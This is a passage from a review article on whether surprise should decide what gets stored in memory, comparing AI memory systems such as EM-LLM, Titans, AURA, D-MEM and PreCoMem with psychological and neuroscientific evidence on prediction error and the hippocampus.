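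A second step then compares the keys of all the tokens and shifts each boundary so that tokens within an event resemble each other and differ from those outside it. One measure of this is modularity, which is how much more similar the tokens in a group are than expected from a random grouping. Another is conductance, the share of total similarity that crosses a boundary, where lower is better. At retrieval, EM-LLM fetches the events most similar to the current query and can also fetch their neighbours in the text, much as people who recall one item from a list tend to recall the next.

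The main comparison is with InfLLM, a system that also retrieves groups of tokens but cuts the text into segments of fixed size. These are the average scores on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents:

| Language model | InfLLM | EM-LLM | Features in the EM-LLM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v2 | 41.9 | 43.7 | Surprise, moved boundaries, neighbouring events |
| Llama 3 | 47.0 | 47.2 | Surprise only |
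| Llama 3.1 | 51.1 | 51.3 | Surprise, moved boundaries |
| Phi 3 | 34.5 | 35.4 | Surprise only |
| Phi 3.5 | 34.2 | 34.9 | Surprise only |

The three versions with surprise alone come closest to isolating its effect, and they gained between 0.2 and 0.9 points. The largest gain, 1.8 points, came from a version with all three features. The table shows only the best overall version for each language model, which slightly favors EM-LLM. Results on individual tasks varied much more. With Mistral, accuracy at finding a passage rose from 64% to 84%, while with Llama 3 the score for finding particular numbers in a long list fell from 23.7 to 16.9.

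Fixed segments are also a weak baseline. In a separate test on English books, Fountas and colleagues measured how well different cuts grouped similar tokens. Fixed segments did worse than random ones, and cuts based on surprise did better than random ones. But moving the boundaries of fixed segments gave higher modularity than surprise alone in all three language models tested, while surprise alone was better on conductance. Starting with surprise and then moving the boundaries gave the best results on both measures. A comparison with random cuts on the LongBench tasks would show more clearly how much surprise contributes to the answers.

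EM-LLM also beat a standard search-based system by about 30% on LongBench, and did better on most tasks than a model that read the whole text at once. These results are for the whole system, and Fountas and colleagues attribute them largely to its retrieval method, in which each layer of the network fetches its own events, whereas ordinary search fetches passages once. Dividing the text into events adds little computation, since the surprisal values already exist and moving the boundaries takes time proportional to the length of the text multiplied by the number of boundaries.

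Gorlo and colleagues also used their robot's score to divide videos into segments. On short clips of everyday activities, it matched human-marked boundaries better than any competing method, with an average F1 score of 0.833 (F1 combines the share of true boundaries found with the share of reported boundaries that are true). On videos of Olympic sports it reached 0.423, against 0.642 for the best method trained on labelled examples. Viewers who know the triple jump mark the transitions from running to jumping to landing, even though they expect each one.

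### Thresholds that adapt to recent surprise

A fixed threshold, like the subjective-timescale agent's, fails when the material changes. Suppose tokens in a children's story average 2 nats of surprisal with a standard deviation of 1, and tokens in a legal contract average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. With a threshold of 3.5 nats, more than half of the contract's tokens might count as surprising. EM-LLM's rule with $\gamma = 1$ sets the threshold at 3 for the story and 6 for the contract, so a token with a surprisal of 5 can start a new event in the story but not in the contract.

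One huge surprise raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so a threshold based on them can miss later events that are far above the usual level. For the scores 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0, the mean plus one standard deviation is about 4.0, so a later event that scored 3 would fall below the threshold. The median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, which puts the robot's threshold at 1.15. The later event would exceed this, but so would a trivial one that scored 1.2, which is why the robot also requires a peak and discards close neighbours.

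Unlike a fixed threshold, which sets how surprising an event must be, an adaptive threshold mostly sets how much the agent stores. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of them exceed the mean by more than one standard deviation, whether the day is calm or chaotic. This steady rate helps an agent with limited storage, but a robot in an empty corridor will keep minor events that it would ignore on a busy street. The rate also depends on $\gamma$, which was 0.001 in the test on books, so a token needed only slightly above-average surprisal to count as a possible boundary.

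### Updating a memory held in a network's weights

Some systems have no list of events. They hold the past in a set of connection strengths that keep changing while the system runs. An influential design of this type comes from Behrouz and colleagues (2025), in *Titans*, who gave a language model a small additional network $M$ as its long-term memory. Each token supplies a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory should return the value when given the key. Its error is

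$$\ell_t = \|M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t\|^2.$$

The gradient of this error shows how the connections would have to change to reduce it. Behrouz and colleagues use this gradient as their measure of surprise. If the memory already returns nearly the right value, the gradient is small and the connections change little.

Titans therefore updates its memory at every token, with no threshold, and surprise determines the size of the update. Weight decay also shrinks old connections, which causes gradual forgetting. Momentum carries part of the previous change over to the next step, so a surprising token still has an effect when the tokens after it are predictable. This matters because news of an accident, for example, may be surprising only in its first few words, while the predictable details that follow are still worth keeping. *ATLAS* (2025), a later design, addresses the same problem by measuring surprise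 over a stretch of text instead of one token at a time.

Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* motivates the design with the claim that people forget routine events and remember surprising ones, but experiments on people have produced conflicting results. Behrouz and colleagues report good results on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieving facts hidden in long texts. These results come from comparisons of whole architectures, including attention, momentum and forgetting, so they do not show what surprise adds. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), other researchers also had trouble repeating the results because the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

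Chen (2026), in *AURA*, turned this kind of memory into one with a true write gate. The purpose was to save memory traffic in robots. A robot that stores a key and a value for every step will eventually run out of space, whereas AURA keeps one matrix $W$ of fixed size. The robot reads from the matrix at every step but writes to it only when a gate opens:

1. The robot's control network, which stays unchanged, summarises the current camera image.
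2. AURA computes the error between the value that $W$ returns for this image and the value it should return, much as Titans does. It then rescales the error by the running mean and standard deviation of recent errors.
3. A small network receives the image summary, the last thing read from memory and the rescaled error. If its output exceeds 0.5, AURA updates $W$. Otherwise $W$ stays exactly as it was.

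Chen calls the signal "action-utility surprise", but the error in step 2 concerns the memory's contents, because a working robot has no correct action to compare its own with. Actions influence the gate through training, when it learns from examples in which the correct action is known and receives a penalty for writing in more than 15% of steps. It should therefore learn to ignore surprises that don't affect what the robot does, such as a flickering light. None of the storage rules above can do this.

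Chen's main test is an artificial memory task. A long stream contains pairs to remember, hidden among irrelevant items, and the system must later give the right partner for each key. With the largest memory, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | Writes per second |
|---|---|---|
| AURA | 1.000 | 2.2 |
| Writes at every step | 1.000 | 20 |
| Writes at random | 0.365 | 3.0 |
| Writes at regular intervals | 0.374 | 2.9 |
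| No memory | 0.254 | 0 |

The random and regular versions wrote slightly more often than AURA and did little better than having no memory. Choosing the right moments therefore matters on this task, as expected when most of the stream is irrelevant. AURA's result comes from only three training runs. With smaller memories its accuracy fell to 0.90 and 0.96, while writing at every step still gave 1.00. On a harder version of the task, AURA roughly matched constant writing with five to six times fewer writes. However, Chen excluded one run in which the gate failed completely, and it failed again when the run was repeated.

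These controls isolate the effect of the gate's choice of moments, but they don't show whether that choice depends on surprise. The gate also receives the image summary, so it could learn to recognise important items directly and ignore the error signal. None of the eight versions in the main comparison removes the error from the gate's inputs. Chen included a gate trained to predict tokens instead of actions, which would have shown whether relevance to action matters. That gate stopped writing, however, so it wasn't a useful comparison. AURA also had 42% more trainable parameters in use than the versions with fixed writing schedules, because those versions didn't train their gates.

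Chen then attached AURA to OpenVLA-OFT, a large robot-control model, in simulated household tasks. AURA succeeded in 14 of 60 attempts with 504 memory writes, while a version that wrote at every step succeeded in 13 with 3,541. OpenVLA-OFT without any added memory also succeeded in 14. The gate therefore didn't reduce success, but the test can't show that it stored anything useful, because adding memory made no difference to success.

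### Surprise and usefulness in conversation

A chatbot that remembers its users faces a similar choice, because most remarks are small talk, while a few reveal something lasting or contradict what it has stored. *D-MEM* (Song and Xin, 2026) builds on A-MEM, a system that turns every remark into a note, links it to related notes and uses a language model to revise the old ones. This becomes slow and costly as notes accumulate, so D-MEM scores each remark first and runs the full process only on those that are both surprising and useful.

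To measure surprise, D-MEM converts the remark into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar stored memory. If the similarity is low compared with recent similarities, surprise is high. In the terms of Barto and colleagues this is novelty rather than surprise, because D-MEM predicts nothing. To measure usefulness, a language model judges whether the remark will matter for moments, for days or weeks, or for months and longer. The two scores, $S$ and $U$, both between 0 and 1, combine as

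$$R = \min\big(1,\; U \times (S + 0.4)\big),$$

and $R$ is zero if $U$ falls below a minimum. D-MEM skips the remark if $R$ is below 0.3, stores a simple note between 0.3 and 0.7, and revises its linked notes from 0.7 upwards. Song and Xin call $R$ a reward prediction error, after the dopamine signal in the brain. But the formula contains no reward and no prediction of one, and it can't be negative.

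Usefulness and surprise play unequal roles in the formula. A completely expected remark is still stored if its usefulness is at least 0.75, but a remark with a usefulness of 0.2 is never stored, because maximal surprise raises its score only to 0.28. Surprise matters most for the upper threshold, which triggers a revision of old notes, because a completely expected remark scores at most 0.4 and can't reach it.

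Song and Xin tested D-MEM on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them, after adding invented small talk until it made up three quarters of the turns. D-MEM used about 80% fewer tokens than A-MEM (319,000 against 1,648,000), and its F1 score for answers was slightly higher (36.9% against 33.6%). On the original conversations, its overall F1 score was also higher (37.4% against 35.9%). There, D-MEM scored much higher on questions that combine several facts (42.7% against 27.0%) but less than half as high as A-MEM on questions about a single fact (21.6% against 44.7%).

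The routing record helps explain that loss. D-MEM skipped 54% of the real remarks but only 43% of the invented small talk. Brief statements of fact, such as someone's occupation, often received a usefulness score near zero, though the simple questions asked about them. All the skipped remarks had low usefulness scores, however surprising they were. The saving therefore comes mainly from the judgement of usefulness, and the accuracy may be partly due to a keyword search that Song and Xin added at the same time. They did not test surprise and usefulness separately. D-MEM is evidence that selective memory can reduce computation, but it provides little evidence about whether surprise should determine what is stored.

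### Discounting surprise when recall is unreliable

A remark may look surprising because the system has retrieved the wrong memories to compare it with. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, built this possibility into their score. PreCoMem holds a list of beliefs about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When the user says something, it retrieves the ten most relevant beliefs and computes

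$$S_{\text{eff}} = \rho\,\big(0.5\,d_{\text{sem}} + 0.5\,d_{\text{conf}}\big).$$

Here $d_{\text{sem}}$ is the difference in meaning between the remark and the retrieved beliefs, and $d_{\text{conf}}$ is the strength of the contradiction between them, as judged by a separate language network. The factor $\rho$ measures how concentrated the retrieval was. It is 1 if a single belief takes the whole relevance score and 0 if all ten are equally relevant. Two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.6, then divide the scores into three regimes:

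- Below 0.2, PreCoMem raises its confidence in the beliefs that the remark supports.
- Between 0.2 and 0.6, it writes a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7. The hypothesis becomes a fact if later remarks bring it to 0.8, and usually fades if none do.
- Above 0.6, it records the remark as a new fact and lowers its confidence in the beliefs that the remark contradicts.

Suppose a user whom PreCoMem lists as a coffee drinker now says that they only drink tea, and the part of the formula in brackets comes to 0.8. The response depends heavily on $\rho$. In this example, one belief takes the largest share of the relevance score and the other nine split the rest equally:

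| Share of the top belief | $\rho$ | $S_{\text{eff}}$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.61 | Correct the old belief |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.36 | Write a hypothesis |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.18 | Reinforce supported beliefs |

In the first case, a fully contradicted belief with a confidence of 0.90 drops to about 0.49, and further contradictions lower it more. In the last case, the system misses a clear contradiction because its recall is too diffuse. In one test by Zhong and colleagues with 600 changes in users' circumstances, this caution delayed a justified correction in 14% of cases, and most of the delays ended by the next stage of the conversation.

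PreCoMem uses surprise to revise its beliefs, but not to decide which events to record. A separate cache stores every turn of the conversation and drops turns only when it is full. This use of surprise is closer to a person revising general knowledge about a friend than to forming an episodic memory.

PreCoMem had the highest overall accuracy on the standard benchmarks, though often by a small margin. On LoCoMo it scored 85.1% against 84.0% for the next best system when both used the language model GPT-4.1, and 73.6% against 71.9% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It also recovered best on a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues designed themselves, in which a user's attitude gradually reverses. With GPT-4.1, it used about 3,100 tokens per LoCoMo question, against 2,700 for the runner-up. A variant that raised both thresholds for users with stable beliefs and lowered them for users with changeable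 ones scored about one point higher.

The ablations, run with GPT-4o-mini, say more about surprise than the rankings do:

| Version | LoCoMo (%) | LongMemEval-S (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.6 | 84.3 |
| Surprise score set to zero | 31.5 | – |
| Responses assigned at random, at the same rates | 61.8 | 72.9 |
| Contradiction only | 67.8 | 77.7 |
| Difference in meaning only | 63.5 | 72.7 |

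The largest drop, to 31.5%, shows only that a memory must accept new information, because with a score of zero PreCoMem reinforces old beliefs at every turn and never writes a new one. The random version is the proper control. It reinforces, guesses and corrects as often as the full system but at the wrong moments, and it loses 11 to 12 points. Some of that loss may come from corrections that damage good beliefs, and storing events at random would not cause such damage.

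When Zhong and colleagues removed the contradiction signal and kept only the difference in meaning, PreCoMem did about as well as with random responses, slightly better on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. This version may have been at a disadvantage because the thresholds had been set for the combined score. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from detecting that a remark conflicts with a particular belief. A change of subject can be just as different in meaning from everything in the store, but it gives the system no reason to correct anything.

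## The case that surprise strengthens memory in people and animals

A designer can make an artificial agent store whatever surprises it. Finding out whether brains do the same takes experiments, and the results are easy to overinterpret. A brain could register surprise without storing anything, and people could remember surprising events better for another reason, such as the attention those events attract. To establish that the brain has a write gate, experiments must show that surprise itself causes storage.

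The best-developed version of the view is PIMMS ("predictive interactive multiple memory signals"), a framework that the psychologists Henson and Gagnepain proposed in 2010. Quent and colleagues, who include Henson, use it to explain why new things are only sometimes memorable.

### What PIMMS predicts

PIMMS treats perception and memory as one hierarchy with at least three levels. The episodic level, at the top, links items to where and when they occurred. The semantic level holds knowledge about kinds of item, and the perceptual level represents features such as colour and shape. Each level predicts the activity of the one below, and a prediction error changes the connections between the two levels to improve the next prediction. Sheep on a city road violate a prediction about which items belong there, so the observer should later recollect the event with its setting. A pink sheep violates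 a prediction about the features of sheep, so the animal should mainly feel familiar when the observer sees it again.

The error in PIMMS is unsigned, and it depends on precision as well as accuracy. A confident wrong prediction produces a larger error than a vague one, and a clearly perceived object produces a larger error than a blurred or unknown one. Quent and colleagues draw the error as the area where the curves for the prediction (the prior) and the sensory evidence do not overlap. In a footnote, they add that the error that drives learning is really the divergence between prior and posterior, a form of Bayesian surprise. They assume the two versions have the same implications.

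A calculation shows where that assumption holds. In it, things lie on a line, with similar things close together. The context predicts something at 0, and the thing that appears is at 4, except in the last row, where it is also at 0. Precise curves have a standard deviation of 1, and vague ones have a standard deviation of 4.

| Situation | SD of prior | SD of evidence | Area without overlap | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
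|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commuter meets sheep in the city | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.10 |
| A sheep farmer meets sheep on a first visit to a city | 4 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| A commuter who has never seen a sheep meets one in the city | 1 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| The same commuter meets a sheep on a first visit to a farm | 4 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| A commuter meets a car in the city | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both measures are highest for the commuter's sheep and low for the first visit to a farm, where everything is new. The most distinctive prediction of PIMMS is that complete novelty should leave little memory, because an observer with no expectations has none to violate. The measures differ for the unknown animal in the familiar city, because the curves overlap little but such vague evidence hardly shifts a firm belief. Quent and colleagues expect some encoding in this case and know of no experiment that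 compares it with complete novelty.

### Violated expectations in one-shot learning

*Does prediction error drive one-shot declarative learning?* (Greve, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test of PIMMS. In each of its five experiments, people saw a scene paired once with a new word or face and later picked its partner from three options. The experiments varied the accuracy of the prediction, its precision, or the clarity of the evidence.

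In Experiment 1, people learned that some kinds of scenes went with positive words and others with negative ones. They then saw new scenes of the same kinds, guessed the tone of the coming word and saw a new adjective. Half of the critical adjectives had the expected tone and half had the opposite tone. Most other trials followed the rule, so only a sixth of all trials in this phase broke it. Training was identical for both conditions up to the critical trial, so the strength of people's prior expectations could not differ between them. People guessed the tone correctly in 91% of the expected cases and 3% of the unexpected ones, which shows that the manipulation worked.

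Experiments 2a to 2c instead varied the strength of the earlier prediction, and the critical face was always completely new. A scene had previously appeared with the same face several times, with one face once, or with six different faces. In Experiment 3, the scenes did not predict the faces. Some faces were clear and others had grey noise over 57% of their pixels, and people had seen half of the faces beforehand.

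| Experiment | People | Condition | Correct pairings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Word of the unexpected tone | 66 |
| | | Word of the expected tone | 60 |
| 2a | 24 | After the same face six times | 50 |
| | | After one face once | 49 |
| | | After six different faces | 45 |
| 2b | 24 | After the same face four or six times | 67 |
| | | After one face once | 64 |
| 2c | 36 | After the same face four or six times | 58 |
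| | | After one face once | 55 |
| 3 | 16 | Clear face, seen beforehand | 74 |
| | | Clear face, new | 67 |
| | | Noisy face, seen beforehand | 68 |
| | | Noisy face, new | 60 |

Guessing would give a score of 33%. The 6-point advantage in Experiment 1 has a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 11 points. The 3-point advantage for strong predictions was not quite significant in Experiment 2b (p = .058) but was significant in the larger Experiment 2c (p = .023).

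All three options in the test came from the critical trials, and in Experiment 1 they had the same tone, so people couldn't succeed by choosing whatever fitted the scene. Greve and colleagues predict that if people had to produce the word themselves, they would have done better on the expected words, because the trained rule would have guided their answers. Some contradictions between studies of surprise may therefore come from differences in the test rather than in encoding.

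Response times gave a second measure of surprise. People judged the sex of each face as quickly as they could. They sped up as a face repeated and slowed down when a new one replaced it. In the strong-prediction condition, those who slowed down more also remembered more of the new pairings, with correlations of .57, .38 and .43 in the three experiments. The time they spent on the new face did not itself predict memory, so longer viewing probably does not explain the correlations.

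Experiment 2 only partly controlled for how familiar the scenes were. People saw the strong-prediction scenes more often than the scenes paired once with a single face, and a familiar scene may be easier to link to something new. Experiment 3 found such a benefit for familiar faces. Greve and colleagues showed every scene twice at the start to reduce the difference in familiarity. The scenes paired with six different faces are a useful check, since people saw them as often as the strong-prediction scenes and still did worse. But those scenes also had more competing faces, which could have interfered with memory for the new one.

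Experiment 1 avoids both problems, but people in it made an explicit guess and saw that it was wrong, which might have made them alert. Greve and colleagues answer that the other experiments gave no such feedback, and that prediction error is the simplest explanation of all five together. This argument depends heavily on Experiment 3, in which nothing violated an expectation in the ordinary sense. Clear and familiar faces may just have taken less effort to perceive, leaving more attention for the pairing. Greve and colleagues concede that a similar explanation could apply to the other experiments too.

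Because the researchers chose which pairings would violate a prediction, Experiment 1 is evidence that breaking the expectation caused the improvement in memory, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Greve and colleagues accept that extra attention may produce the effect, although they point out that something must first trigger the attention, and a failed prediction is the obvious candidate. Experiments 2 and 3 tested memory within minutes, after a distracting task that lasted less than a minute, so they provide little evidence about which memories last.

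### A day later, and a fraction of a second later

In *Musical expectations modulate declarative memory formation*, Benes, Panitz and colleagues (2026) tested memory after 24 hours. Sixty people listened to 40 phrases from Bach chorales, played on either a mandolin or a harp. For one instrument, 75% of the phrases ended harmoniously and the rest ended with a clash. For the other, the proportions were reversed. Four unrelated pictures appeared during each phrase, two before the ending and two after it.

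The researchers estimated each listener's expectations with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. They then compared each phrase's unsigned prediction error with memory for its four pictures. Larger errors were associated with better recognition (b = 0.058, p = .032). An increase of one standard deviation in surprise raised the odds of recognising a picture by about 6%, which would raise a 60% chance of recognition to about 61.4%. A simple comparison of expected and unexpected endings narrowly missed significance (p = .054).

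The link between surprise and memory also held for pictures that people saw before the surprising ending, and if anything it was stronger for those pictures. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that stores each experience according to how surprising it is. Surprise might strengthen memories from the preceding seconds. Benes and colleagues also suggest that anticipating an uncertain ending might matter more than the ending itself.

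The effect could also come from when the phrases were presented. The model starts with no expectation, so its error for an ordinary ending begins at 0.5 and falls towards about 0.25 as the listener learns. For the three quarters of phrases with ordinary endings, the larger errors therefore tended to come early in the session. People may remember early pictures better for reasons unrelated to surprise, and the published analysis did not adjust for a phrase's position in the session. Better memory for early pictures would also explain why the effect appeared before the ending. The study is therefore modest evidence that surprise is associated with better memory, and weaker evidence that surprise improves memory.

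Hu, Tran and Rideaux (2026), in *Faster But Less Precise*, measured the effect of expectation almost immediately after people saw something. Forty people watched dark spots flash around a circle and judged, for example, whether each was on the left or the right. The next spot was predictable because it stayed on the same side, or switched sides, 75% of the time. Its exact position within that area was random, which made it less likely that the results came from the eye adapting to one location. On a tenth of the trials, people then moved a marker to where the spot had been.

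People responded faster and more accurately to expected flashes than to unexpected ones, but reproduced their locations less precisely. A program that decoded a flash's location from electrical activity recorded at the scalp (EEG) was also less accurate for expected flashes, starting about 120 milliseconds after the flash. People with a larger difference in decoding accuracy also tended to have a larger difference in precision.

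The University of Sydney's *Researchers discover how our brains react to surprise* (2026) presents this as the reason people remember unexpected events more vividly. That goes further than the experiment, which tested locations immediately, not after a delay. Hu and colleagues also compared their results with those of 79 people from an earlier study in which the flashes were unpredictable. Precision was no higher for unexpected flashes than in this baseline, and it was lower for expected ones. The difference therefore came from expectation removing detail rather than surprise adding any. Keeping less detail about predictable events would also save storage, without any special treatment of surprising ones.

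Some experiments have found no benefit. Turan, Spiertz and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Twists*, taught people pairs of objects over two days. On the third day they replaced the second object of some pairs with a new one, and placed other new objects after intact pairs. The 35 people in the analysis remembered the replacements no better than the other new objects, although an earlier experiment with a similar design had found an advantage. The studies in *Expectation of irrelevant novel stimuli has no consistent effect on recognition memory* found only sporadic differences, though these favoured unexpected items. A real effect of a few percentage points would produce these mixed results in small samples, but so would an effect that depends on conditions nobody has yet identified.

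### New things and unexpected things

Researchers often use "novelty" for both newness and violated expectation. Barto and colleagues quote the neuroscientists O'Keefe and Nadel, who call a naked man walking into a classroom novel because the event is unexpected. The difference matters because many experiments on novelty change both at once. In the 1995 word-list design described earlier, people remembered new words better than repeated ones. But the second list contained many repeats, so people may have come to expect them, and the new words may have stood out because they were unexpected.

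Quent and colleagues cite an experiment by Kafkas and Montaldi that separates unexpectedness from newness. When repeated words were rare, the advantage of new words reversed and people remembered the repeated words better, so unexpectedness mattered more than newness. Other findings fit the prediction that people remember little of what is completely new. In random lists, which create few expectations, people remember real words better than invented ones and known melodies better than unknown ones. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because familiar words and melodies are easier to memorise for many reasons.

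*Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* (Reichardt, Polner and Simor, 2020) uses the distinction between novelty and surprise to explain why experiments on novelty give conflicting results. An unfamiliar abstract pattern is new, but it may cause little surprise in an observer who has no detailed prediction about patterns. An odd word in a uniform list violates a clear prediction, and such oddities improve memory more reliably.

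Unexpectedness also seems to affect recollection, the kind of memory that defines an episode. In an experiment reported in *Striatal and midbrain connectivity with the hippocampus selectively boosts memory*, people did not know that a memory test would follow. They later showed more recollection of familiar items that had appeared unexpectedly. Turan and colleagues review a study in which Kafkas and Montaldi found that unexpected events increased recollection while expected ones increased familiarity. The effect on recollection supports the case for episodic storage, which an effect on familiarity alone would not.

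### Mismatch responses in the hippocampus

If the hippocampus stores failed predictions, it needs access to both the prediction and the outcome. *How the Human Brain Detects Unexpected Events* (Gross, 2006) outlines the standard proposal, in which area CA3 of the hippocampus supplies a prediction from stored memories and the neighbouring area CA1 compares it with sensory input that arrives through the entorhinal cortex.

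Kumaran and Maguire tested this idea with brain scans in 2006 and 2007. People saw sequences of four objects, such as A, B, C, D, then saw them again in the same order, a partly changed order (A, B, D, C) or a fully scrambled one. Activity in the hippocampus was highest for the partly changed order, where A and B set up the expectation of C and then D appeared. If the hippocampus responded to newness, the scrambled order should have produced the most activity. This is good evidence that the brain registers a violated prediction. However, the 2007 study did not test later memory, so it doesn't establish that the response helped to store anything. Quent and colleagues report that studies with a memory test generally found that activity in the regions responding to surprise also predicted later memory, but this subsequent memory effect is still a correlation.

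Single cells in rats behave similarly. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* describes an experiment by Fyhn and colleagues in which rats learned to find an escape platform in a ring-shaped pool. Once they had learned its location, their CA1 cells were fairly quiet. When the researchers moved the platform, the cells fired more as the rats found it. Firing did not increase if the platform moved on every trial, even though each location was just as much of a change, because the rats had no settled expectation to violate. *The cognitive nuances of surprising events* (Valenti, Mikus and Klausberger, 2018) reports that CA1 cells in mice also changed their firing in response to unexpected stimuli.

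The hippocampus responds to only some failed predictions, though. Varga, Raykov and colleagues (2025) found in *Hippocampal mismatch signals are based on episodic memories and not schematic knowledge* that it responded to mismatches with memories of specific events. Other brain networks responded to unexpected situations more broadly, including those that conflicted with general knowledge. This is a problem for the commuter example, because city drivers expect no sheep based on general knowledge as well as memories of particular drives. If a conflict with general knowledge also leads to an episodic memory, another region may have to send the signal.

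Practice can also change how the hippocampus responds to prediction error. *The role of the hippocampus in weighting expectations during inference under uncertainty* found no such response in people who had practised the task extensively. The hippocampus may respond to simple surprises only while there is still something to learn, which would fit Bayesian surprise better than surprisal.

### Ripples before an unpredictable picture

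Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. The electrodes can also record ripples, brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus that many researchers associate with replay. In *Human hippocampal ripples tune cortical responses based on predicted uncertainty*, Frank, Moratti and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,728 ripples in 17 patients while the patients watched a series of coloured shapes and pressed the matching button.

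Each block used four shapes, and the probabilities changed from block to block. This let the researchers separate surprisal from prediction uncertainty, which they measured as entropy, the average surprisal of the possible outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The greatest surprises occur in fairly predictable blocks. If all four shapes are equally likely, entropy and the surprisal of every shape are both 2 bits. If one shape has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, entropy falls to 1.36 bits, but each rare shape has a surprisal of 3.32 bits.

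Ripples became more frequent with uncertainty, mainly between 800 and 600 milliseconds before a shape appeared, but not with surprise. In a separate set of recordings, words in an unusual font produced no more ripples than ordinary words. Another hippocampal signal, fast gamma activity, did increase with surprisal from about 160 milliseconds after the shape appeared. When a ripple preceded a surprising shape, the fusiform cortex, a visual region, responded faster.

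Frank and colleagues suggest that ripples prepare the cortex to give more weight to the coming prediction error. If so, prediction uncertainty would play a role in encoding even before anything surprising happens. The gamma response supports the claim that the hippocampus registers surprise, while the ripples are better evidence of a response to uncertainty. But the task did not require patients to remember anything, and the study did not test their memory later, so neither result shows that they stored the surprising shapes.

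### From a mismatch to a lasting trace

A surprise signal has to change connections between cells before it can create a memory. Lisman and Grace proposed a route in 2005, in which the hippocampus and the dopamine cells of the midbrain form a loop:

1. CA1 detects a mismatch between CA3's prediction and the current input.
2. A signal travels from the hippocampus through the striatum to the ventral tegmental area, a group of dopamine cells in the midbrain.
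3. Those cells release dopamine back in the hippocampus.
4. Dopamine promotes long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections that were recently active.

Lisman and Grace called the trigger "novelty", but the comparison in the first step detects a violated expectation. Much of the animal evidence, however, comes from placing rodents in new environments, where they may have few expectations to violate. That evidence supports the later steps of the loop more strongly than the idea that prediction error starts it.

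Synaptic tagging explains how an event could strengthen a memory that formed earlier. In 1997, Frey and Morris found that weak stimulation of a connection between cells strengthened it only temporarily but left a chemical tag, which lasts for about 90 minutes. If strong stimulation elsewhere on the same cells triggered the production of certain proteins during this period, the tagged connection captured them and the strengthening lasted. Later researchers applied the idea to behaviour. A rat normally forgets something it has learned weakly, but being in a new environment shortly before or after the lesson can make the memory last.

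Takeuchi and colleagues (2016) extended this work in mice by controlling the cells they thought were responsible. Mice that explored something new after learning remembered better the next day. Stimulating cells in the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem, with light had the same effect without any new experience. Blocking dopamine receptors in the hippocampus prevented the improvement, but blocking noradrenaline receptors did not, even though the locus coeruleus is best known for releasing noradrenaline. Novelty still improved memory when the ventral tegmental area was shut down, so the loop that Lisman and Grace described can't be the only route.

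This is the strongest causal evidence about mechanism, because the researchers activated the cells directly and showed that locus coeruleus activity can make a memory last. But the light did not create a prediction error, and the natural trigger was novelty. PIMMS predicts little learning from complete novelty, and Quent and colleagues acknowledge that animal findings of this kind are hard to fit into the framework. Memory also improved for a different event from the novel one, whereas a gate that stores surprising events would improve memory for the surprising event itself.

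Researchers also disagree about what activates the locus coeruleus. Schomaker and Meeter link it to surprise, and link novelty to the dopamine cells of the midbrain. Duszkiewicz and colleagues link it to experiences that have little in common with past ones, and link milder novelty to the ventral tegmental area. In people, pupil size is an indirect measure of locus coeruleus activity, because noradrenaline contributes to dilation. In the experiment reported in *Eyes on Memory*, pupils widened for unexpected items and narrowed for expected ones, and in both cases a larger change predicted stronger memory. This suggests that there are two ways of encoding well, only one of which depends on surprise.

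In people, evidence for the dopamine route is mostly correlational. *Striatal and midbrain connectivity with the hippocampus selectively boosts memory* links unexpected items to stronger coupling between the midbrain, the striatum and the hippocampus. However, the memory results came from a separate experiment, so they don't show that people were more likely to remember the items that came with stronger coupling.

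Experiments in schools resemble the rodent experiments more closely. Ballarini and colleagues found in 2013 that an unusual science or music lesson improved children's memory for unrelated material studied up to an hour before or after it, but not four hours before or after. A later study found the same in high-school students. In the laboratory, Fenker and colleagues found that new scenes improved memory for unrelated words, but another team did not find the effect. Some reported benefits also appear within seconds or minutes, too soon for protein capture to explain them.

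Tagging also changes what a write gate would look like, because the weak memory already exists when the novel event occurs and the later chemistry determines only whether it lasts. This fits the view that selection happens through forgetting. Quent and colleagues instead hold that prediction error affects how strongly the brain initially encodes an event. Both could be true, with one process acting during the event and the other over the following hour.

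### A gate or a graded boost

In PIMMS, the effect is graded, with larger errors leading to stronger encoding. Reichardt and colleagues propose something closer to the thresholds used in artificial agents. They suggest that an unexpected event improves learning only if it is unexpected enough to interrupt current thought and redirect attention. A new colleague in the office might do this, but a familiar colleague's new shirt might not. The threshold could vary with motivation, uncertainty and the complexity of the surroundings, much as the robot's threshold adapted to recent events.

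People remember some well-predicted events, which they couldn't do if surprise were a strict gate on memory. In Experiment 1 by Greve and colleagues, people chose the right word in 60% of the expected cases. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-three chance, they knew about 40% of the expected pairings and 49% of the unexpected ones. The contrast isn't perfect, because the training predicted only the tone of a word, so even the expected words involved some error. Still, surprise changed the odds of remembering a pairing far less than it would under an on/off rule.

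Many other studies fit a smooth curve to their data. Pupillo and Bruckner (2023), in *Signed and unsigned effects of prediction error on memory*, describe the usual method in research on reward, where researchers still dispute whether the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Researchers estimate the error on each trial and use logistic regression to relate it to the chance of recognising an item. Benes and colleagues used a similar method with music. This kind of analysis shows that memory improves as error grows, but it assumes a smooth curve and so can't rule out a threshold.

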